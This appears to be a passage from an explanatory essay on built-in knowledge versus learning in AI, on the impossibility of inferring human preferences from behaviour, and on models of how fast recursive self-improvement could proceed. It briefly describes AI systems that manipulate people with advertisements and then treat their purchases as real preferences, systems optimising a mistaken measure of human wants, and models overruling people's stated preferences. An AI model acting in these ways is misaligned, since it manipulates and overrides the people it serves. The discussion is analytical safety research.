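Melkikh later connected instinct with the theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem and hypothesis of instinctive animal behavior* (2014). The theorems require only a bias, but his much stronger conclusion comes from his proof's first assumption, that the system can't create new patterns. A simple program can create them with only a measure of similarity as its built-in bias. It stores each labelled picture it receives and gives a new picture the label of the most similar one. After one picture of a giraffe, it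 can label others, although its programmer never mentioned giraffes.

Melkikh, Khrennikov and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Quantum Metalanguage and The New Cognitive Synthesis*, extend the argument to recursive self-improvement. They say it is impossible in principle because an algorithm that replaces itself would have to contain the new algorithm in advance. AutoML-Zero did contain neural networks in advance, in the sense that its operations could be combined to make them. In that sense, a program that lists every possible string of symbols contains every algorithm, and the hard part is finding the good ones.

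### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet doubts that a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, would learn to use eight arms or survive more than a few days. In his view, the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he adds that Chomsky has argued convincingly that language is innate too. He thinks the brain may also be specialised for social behaviour and common sense.

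In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky treats this as an open empirical question. The part of the brain that controls movement might be unable to learn a new body, like a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Or it might be able to learn but start with a strong expectation, like Laplace's rule starting from a count of 72 heads and 26 tails. Built-in knowledge of the wrong kind would slow this second learner but not stop it. With a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, it would still give heads a probability of about 13% after 1,000 tosses, but under 8% after 10,000.

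He also points out that people have more than one way to learn. They could work out how to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them to do. Chollet is right that some experience is necessary, but we can't infer from this how much. Needing three days to learn to control an octopus body would hardly hold an AI system back.

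### What AlphaGo Zero started with

Yudkowsky's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human reasoning in the same way. He says human civilisation also taught itself, since nobody else was there to teach it.

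DeepMind described the program as starting from a blank slate, and Marcus disputes this. He writes cognition as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. On a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ close to it. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go and the layout of the board from the start. Its programmers also gave it tree search, which works through moves and replies, and a network suited to patterns that recur across the board. It could exploit the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. For chess, where that isn't true, DeepMind took this last feature out.

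A later DeepMind program, MuZero, weakens part of this objection. When looking ahead, it predicted the consequences of moves with a model it had learned instead of with the rules, and it still matched its predecessor at Go. But it kept the tree search, and it was still given the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game.

Both programs needed a lot of training. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, less than a fortieth of AlphaGo Zero's total. AlphaGo Zero could play so many because a computer can easily play Go against itself, but it can't generate true facts about people that way.

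Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program by self-play alone on a version without messages. Its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and the researchers concluded that self-play might not be enough. Meta's Cicero (2022) learned from human games and messages, and its designers also built in a planning component. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average. Marcus had named Diplomacy as a game that demands an understanding of other minds, and Cicero got part of that understanding from data and part from its designers.

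Marcus concedes that his positive case is weaker than his criticism, because nobody has systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. He once proposed ten candidates, including objects, causality and cost-benefit analysis, and later thought that inferring other people's intentions might belong on the list. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate.

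The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for LeCun's side in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. Sutton advises researchers to build in methods for discovering such knowledge instead of what people have already discovered.

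Sutton's history is good evidence about subjects where more computing also brings more useful experience. It is weaker evidence about learning from a few observations of a person, because faster computers do not supply more of those observations. Sutton has also said that language models are an ambiguous case, because they use enormous computing power but also take in a great deal of human knowledge.

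### A benchmark from infant research

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like Woodward's into a test for machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode shows the model eight short trials, then a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected ending. The model succeeds if its surprise score is higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

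The training set contains 28,000 episodes, all with expected endings. They teach the parts of each task separately. Some show an agent moving to a single object, and others show an agent repeatedly choosing one of two objects right next to it. To pass the test, a model has to combine these lessons. The researchers tried three main neural networks, two that predict the agent's next move and one that predicts the next video frame:

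| What the model should expect | Moves, simple network | Moves, recurrent network | Video, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Preferences belong to particular agents | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| An efficient agent avoids an inefficient path, even one that takes no longer than the efficient one | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Only agents that have acted efficiently will do so again | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
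| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The simple network's 26.3% is more informative than a score near 50%, because it shows that the network learned a definite rule from the eight trials. That rule was "goes to this place", which Woodward's infants rejected. The recurrent networks, which process the trials in order, mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. All three networks were trained on thousands of episodes in which agents preferred particular objects, but they failed to apply that evidence to longer journeys.

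The team later tested 11-month-old infants on the same benchmark. The infants expected agents to pursue objects instead of places and to move efficiently. They needed only eight trials in the new medium, but they already had 11 months of experience. Nobody has tested whether the videos used to train the machines would also help infants.

A model with built-in assumptions about agents did much better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) assumes that agents have goals and differ in their preferences and efficiency. It uses the eight trials to estimate these for each agent and reports near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. This is strong evidence that knowledge about agents reduces the data a learner needs, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is necessary. In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues set new records for neural networks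 on three of the five tasks with a network that represents a scene as objects and the relations between them, which is a much more general assumption.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, measures how much a language model can learn from about the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13, or on 10 million in a smaller track. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

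In the first year, the best entries beat models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's combined score. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence over the ungrammatical one about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words, though its designers had built in no grammar. But it scored under 60% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, including social situations, and guessing would score 50%. The amount of text a child is exposed to seems to contain much more information about grammar than about people, and children mostly learn about people in other ways.

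These models are also trained on the same text far more times than a child hears it. Many entrants made repeated passes over their text until the 2025 rules limited them to ten. In 2024, the organisers found that entries trained with more computing power generally did better. The results therefore show that a general learner can manage with few words, but they do not show that it needs little training.

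Chomsky's example remains difficult for such models. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of neural network on transcripts of adults talking to children and tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. Both kinds predicted ordinary child-directed speech well, but the questions they produced fitted an incorrect rule based on word order better than the correct rule. Children may have a bias that these networks lack, or they may learn the correct rule from information that transcripts leave out.

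### What language models absorb from people

Large language models get their knowledge of people from what people have written. Psychologists test this knowledge with tasks they also give to children. In a false-belief task, Ana puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands that Ana doesn't know Ben moved it says she will look in the drawer.

Michal Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 new tasks of this kind, so that a model couldn't have memorised them. Each came in eight versions, including ones where Ana sees the move, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, while models from a few months earlier solved 20%. Tomer Ullman had found in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. For instance, when a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent,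 GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate.

Knowing what someone believes is different from predicting what they will do. SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests both with short stories. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the person in the story knew about the problem over 95% of the time. But it correctly predicted what the person would do, such as whether the shopper would pay for the milk or complain, only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, predicted correctly about 84% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, but GPT-4o's results show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it.

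Centaur is the most direct attempt to predict people's choices. To build it, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then had it predict the choices of people who weren't in the training data, given the instructions and each person's earlier choices. Centaur's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

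Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Llama had learned enough from text to come close to models that specialists had built for the purpose. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure.

No designer had to write down how people think for any of this, so it is evidence against the claim that designers must supply such knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against Spelke or Chomsky, because the training text was written by people who already had whatever evolution gives them and who constantly describe one another's beliefs and motives. Llama was also trained on about 100,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard.

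Critics also doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some experiments, and the model still predicted many choices well, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of earlier answers. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256.

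## Can a learner tell what people want from what they do?

A learner cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone, even if it can predict everything they do. The same behaviour can come from different wants combined with different ways of acting on them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; NeurIPS 2018). They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, but unlike the theorems about search and learning, it cannot be avoided by preferring simple explanations.

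### Three explanations of one lunch

Dana can have curry or soup for lunch, and she orders the curry. At least three explanations fit:

| What Dana wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Curry more than soup | Picks what she wants more | Curry |
| Soup more than curry | Picks what she wants less | Curry |
| Neither | Always orders curry | Curry |

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each row combines a reward with a planner. The reward, $R$, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, $p$, is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, so it contains all the person's good judgement, biases and mistakes. The behaviour, $\pi$, is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. A pair fits the behaviour if

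$$p(R)=\pi$$

In the first row, Dana is rational and her reward $R$ is, say, 1 for curry and −1 for soup. In the second row, she is perfectly perverse and her reward is $-R$. In the third, her reward is zero for both meals and her planner doesn't use it.

Dana's order gives no reason to prefer the first explanation, even though it is the only one that seems sensible. Suppose she prefers one of the meals. There are four possible planners: pick the preferred meal, pick the other one, always order curry, and always order soup. Whichever meal she prefers, two of the four lead her to order curry. If every planner gets equal weight, her order is therefore no evidence of which meal she prefers. In general, with $N$ possible rewards and $B$ possible behaviours, exactly $B^{N-1}$ planners produce the observed behaviour from any given reward. The learning theorem relies on the same kind of count.

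Watching more lunches doesn't help the learner. If Dana orders curry in 100 restaurants, all 100 orders fit a planner that always picks the meal she wants less. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ completely, including what Dana would order from menus she will never see, so it has nothing left to observe.

The ambiguity matters once somebody acts on the answer. A helper who orders for Dana may bring her the meal she wants less, and one who tosses a coin will do so half the time, whichever meal she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to longer tasks. Whatever the helper does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the maximum possible loss.

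### Why simplicity does not help

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to give more weight to explanations with a short description length. For any behaviour $\pi$, however, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit it and are about as short as any pair can be. They call these pairs degenerate:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
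- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

If the second pair were right, Dana would want everything she ever does, including spilling curry on her shirt.

The proof first shows that any pair that fits also describes $\pi$, because one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces it. It then shows that a program that produces $\pi$ needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate pairs. So if the shortest pair that fits takes a million bits, and the extra instructions take 200 in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

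A similar argument shows that simplicity can barely distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The instruction "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", and reversing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make the list longer. So even if a learner somehow found the true pair of instruction and rewards, an almost equally simple pair would imply that Dana wants the opposite.

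The degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest, but the true pair could still be shorter if Dana's real wants and habits were the shortest way to generate her behaviour. Each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so a 200-bit advantage would be enough for the learner to favour the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that Dana's real wants and habits are not the shortest way, but they don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

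The main argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify how large every mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of their behaviour includes the prices they paid, but not how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. These are good reasons to expect the true pair to be longer than a description of the behaviour alone, but they don't prove it.

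Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also makes no difference, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part.

Simplicity helps with the ordinary theorems because they concern cases the learner hasn't seen, where a wrong rule eventually makes a false prediction. Dana's three explanations always make the same predictions, so no observation can rule any of them out. *Impossibility Results in AI* lists the no-free-lunch theorems as limits on induction, and it lists limits on deducing preferences under indistinguishability, where different causes produce identical data.

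### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring a reward from behaviour, avoids the problem by assuming a planner. The simplest version assumes that people always choose what is best for them. A more forgiving version, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they usually do. If curry is worth $d$ more to Dana than soup, she orders it with probability

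$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how reliably she chooses. With $\beta=1$, she orders curry 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 90% of the time if it is worth 2.2 more. A learner that sees her order curry nine times out of ten can therefore infer that $d$ is about 2.2. The assumption rules out the perverse explanation, because $\beta$ can't be negative.

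But it treats every mistake as random. If Dana wants the soup for her health but gives in to the smell of curry nine times out of ten, the learner concludes that she strongly prefers curry. The methods also usually assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies people who are still learning. For example, Dana may order the curry on her first visit only to find out whether she likes it.

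Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some ambiguity about the reward remains even when a standard assumption about planners is exactly right. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but they prove that there is no such guarantee in a new environment. Observing the same person in several environments may help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward carries over if those environments differ from one another in the right way.

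If the assumption is slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be very wrong. Skalse and Abate show this for errors in the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for arriving later. Suppose Dana values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. A gain of 9 today that always brings a loss of 10 tomorrow is then worth nothing to her, so she would make the same choices whether or not her reward included it. A learner that assumes 91% would count the combination as a loss of 0.1. If both amounts were a million times larger, Dana still wouldn't care, but the learner would calculate a loss of 100,000, which could outweigh everything she does care about.

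These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they don't show how often the method fails with real people, who may never have such strange wants. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study, *Human irrationality* (2021), in which a wrong planner led to large errors, which shrank as the planner became more accurate. The study also gives an example where a known bias helps the learner. A rational person avoids a dangerous hole near two prizes whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers.

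### Learning the mistakes from data

A system could try to learn which mistakes people make instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each type was tested with and without random noise, making 12 kinds of agent in total. A neural network served as the planner, and each method used 8,000 examples of behaviour.

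The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a system would earn by acting on the reward it had inferred. They also measured how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the agent's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the averages over the 12 kinds of agent:

| Method | Share of maximum reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
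|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Start with a rational planner, then learn planner and reward together | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% | 69.1% |

The method that started from scratch was the best at predicting all 12 kinds of agent and by far the worst at inferring what they wanted. The rewards it inferred helped its own planner predict actions, but they were useless to a system that treated them as the agents' actual goals. The theorem would lead us to expect this of a learner trained only to fit behaviour.

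The two methods that learned biases successfully had extra information. One knew what the agents wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, and the other started by assuming the agents were nearly rational. Both also assumed that an agent plans the same way in every task. With these starting points, learning biases from behaviour worked better than using a fixed assumption about them.

However, the neural network made planning less accurate. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of rational planning, the system earned 98.1% of the maximum from watching a rational agent, compared with 87–89% for the two successful learning methods. The exact model still earned at least 87% with every biased agent that acted without randomness, but only 8.7% with an otherwise rational agent that chose somewhat randomly. The researchers concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit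 of learning the biases. Their agents were also much simpler than people, so the experiment is better evidence that a system can predict behavior without understanding it than of how well either method would work on people.

### Speech, regret and looking inside

Dana's own account of what she wanted doesn't settle the question, because speech is behaviour too. The complete list $\pi$ already includes her answer to every question anyone could ask, and it fits a Dana who always says the opposite of what she means as well as it fits a sincere one. If she says afterwards that she regrets the curry, a learner can't conclude from $\pi$ alone that she had wanted the soup, although most people would.

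A learner can treat people's words as evidence of what they want if it assumes that they mostly mean what they say. This is a much smaller assumption than a full catalogue of human biases, and it lets the learner use an enormous amount of material. It isn't perfectly reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

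A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The action is the same, but the calculations differ. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see which calculation it performed, though they would have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that. Nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

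### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, even though people judge what others want all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The core knowledge of agents that Spelke describes could be one source.

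A learner has to start with some assumption, but it may be quite small. People usually know what they were trying to do, even when it went wrong, so someone can learn from her own case how wants lead to actions and mistakes, then assume that others choose in roughly the same way. That first step resembles Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards. Culture probably supplies some of the other assumptions people use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

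### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

A language model can't draw on human experience of its own, but it has been trained on many accounts of people's wants, actions and regrets. Models that predict human choices well may still not have absorbed the right assumptions, because degenerate pairs of goals and decision procedures also predict those choices perfectly. Recent work on training models from human feedback is more informative about whether they have.

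In that kind of training, people compare two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. Usually, one value of $\beta$ applies to every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes the value where a judgement seems biased. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead of 1, Dana picks a meal worth 1 more only 52% of the time instead of 73%, so a single choice is very weak evidence of what she wants. Varying $\beta$ this way improved the learned rewards even when the detection of biases was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism, since a language model may end up overruling people's stated preferences.

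The assumptions also depend on which language model supplies them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and traces differences in their values back to the underlying language models. The researchers then built their own reward models from different language models, using the same human preference data, and the differences persisted. So learning from a great deal of text doesn't give every model the same assumptions about what people want.

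Some of those readings may be wrong. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models show certain human biases partly because they mistake people's behaviour for their preferences. For example, a study might report that diners order the first dish on a menu too often. A model could take this as evidence that the first dish is good and recommend it, even though the study called the habit a bias. If the paper is right, research on human mistakes could make models more likely to repeat them.

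### Predicting a person and improving on her choices

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete list of what a person would do after any series of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considered even this problem wide open.

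Christiano pointed out that predicting people's choices more accurately isn't enough to tell what they want. A perfect model of Dana predicts exactly when she would order curry. But to make better choices for her, a system also has to know which of her choices were mistakes, and a record of her choices doesn't show that. A simple model of mistakes is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

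The theorem therefore requires a learner to have some built-in assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, such as that people usually try to get what they want and usually mean what they say. The assumption can be rough rather than a detailed theory of human psychology, because data can refine it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. It could come from a designer, evolution or a language model's training text, although the people who wrote that text already made such assumptions.

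Not knowing what people want would do little to slow most gains in capability. For example, a system that looks for faster training algorithms only needs to measure training time and count correct labels. Christiano himself expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts, without solving the problem of inferring goals.

A real learner could still predict poorly in unfamiliar situations, because it never has the complete list $\pi$. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour also leaves an agent's beliefs partly undetermined, which limits what an observer can predict when circumstances change. Dana may order curry because she likes it or because she wrongly believes the soup contains nuts. Both explanations fit her past orders, but they lead to different predictions once the menu lists the soup as "nut-free".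 More data does help here, because her next order can show which explanation was wrong.

The problem is larger when the goal is to give people what they want. A self-improving system with a mistaken measure of human wants would keep the changes that raise that measure, whether or not they help anyone. It could also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

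## How would better search change the speed of takeoff?

Suppose the sceptics are right and research is blind sampling. A laboratory draws ideas for a better training algorithm at random, tests them and keeps the best. If the values of the ideas follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the best of 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above it. The best of 10,000 will be 3.9 above it, and the best of a million 4.9. To gain one more standard deviation, the laboratory would have to test about 240 million ideas.

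A machine that only ran more trials would therefore make slow progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a similar scenario, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts an amount of work $w$ into improving itself gains only $\log(w)$. If $w$ is a million units, the gain is about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those along with the original million raises the next gain by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Yudkowsky's evidence against this scenario is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this comparison is very oversimplified.

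Progress is slow because the search draws on the same pool of ideas throughout. If better AI raises the whole bell curve by one standard deviation, the best of 100 ideas is 3.5 standard deviations above the old average. A blind searcher would need about 2,500 trials to match that, or 25 times as many. With a million ideas, the same shift gives a best result that would take 240 million blind trials to match, or 240 times as many. The good research team's hit rate of one in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for blind changes, is equivalent to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations.

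The effect also depends on how much an idea's value rises with each standard deviation. If each one multiplied the value by ten, the best of 10,000 ideas would typically be worth about 20 times the best of 100, and even blind sampling would produce large gains.

### When each doubling is quicker than the last

To see whether better search would speed up takeoff, we need to know how each improvement affects the next. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example: the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling of efficiency roughly every nine months. A simple equation for the growth of $A$ is

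$$\text{growth rate of } A = k\,A^{\varphi}$$

Here $k$ sets the initial pace, and $\varphi$ (phi) determines whether the pace rises or falls as $A$ grows. Better AI does more research, which speeds up growth, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows it down. $\varphi$ is the strength of the first effect minus the strength of the second.

Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-\varphi}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the results are:

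| $\varphi$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years |

At $\varphi = 0.2$ the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only 7.7 years. At $\varphi = -0.2$ growth continues forever but keeps slowing. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, since the first two doublings together take 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 years.

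*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares feedback with growing difficulty. In its basic model, higher initial research productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the process amplifies itself. This corresponds to raising $k$ in the equation above without changing $\varphi$. Better search would do the same if it made every project ten times as productive but had no further effect.

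Showing that $\varphi$ is negative rules out endless acceleration, but a higher $k$ could still produce a large and very fast takeoff. If $\varphi = -0.2$, the growth rate always falls over time, but multiplying $k$ by ten shortens the first doubling from a year to about five weeks. The growth rate doesn't fall back to its original level until $A$ has grown 100,000-fold, which takes about six years. Without the speed-up, $A$ would have grown only 25-fold in that time.

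The same paper finds that sharing improvements can make a group of organisations self-amplifying even when none of them would be on its own. If so, Hanson's argument against a single runaway project would not rule out a runaway industry.

### Returns to research

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models derive $\varphi$ from a theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory,

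$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ their basic productivity. $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as $A$ rises.

If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. A computer that can run 1,000 AI researchers today can run 2,000 once they need half the computing power. If $C$ is the available computing power, then $L = CA$ and the growth rate becomes $\delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so $\varphi = \lambda - \beta$. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $\varphi$ is 0.2, and swapping the two values gives −0.2.

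Returns to research measure how much technology improves when research effort grows by a given proportion. In this model, permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by $2^{\lambda/\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, technology more than doubles, which then supplies more than enough AI researchers to double research effort again.

Evidence from other fields shows that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. His other main example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

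But Moore's law is poor evidence for a negative $\varphi$. In those 43 years, the number of transistors grew about three-million-fold, while the research effort behind each doubling grew only 18-fold. This puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 5, above the threshold of 1. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the better chips would have supplied far more research labour than the next doubling required. The calculation leaves out factories and machinery, which programs can't provide by running faster. Returns may also be lower in software.

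The estimates for software and AI are less clear. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that returns might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields.

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into two links. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of the loop is the product of the two links. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 1.4%, the loop has a strength of 0.7. If better algorithms stopped making AI more capable, the loop would fail, however good AI was at research. They measure capability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For growth to keep accelerating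 on its own, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent AI is 9% and rising.

### Can better researchers make up for limited computing power?

These models of feedback assume that more AI researchers produce more research even when computing power stays the same. But every test of a training algorithm uses computing power, so a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one computer may achieve little more than ten would.

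Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and the laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power. If $\sigma$ is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the effort less than doubles, however many researchers it adds. If $\sigma$ is 0, the extra researchers add nothing.

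Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their two specifications gave opposite answers:

- When they counted raw computing power, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can readily replace each other.
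- When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that neither can replace the other.

The difference comes from the growth of the largest models. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as we would expect if it could replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive relative to staff. Companies still spent relatively more on these experiments, as we would expect if they couldn't manage without them.

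If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires only that $\lambda$ exceed $\beta$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it requires a negative $\beta$, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find a negative $\beta$ fairly implausible, because even a constant team of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

Chen and colleagues call this split the empirical crux of the debate. The data are too weak to settle it, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments for every company and year, so they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

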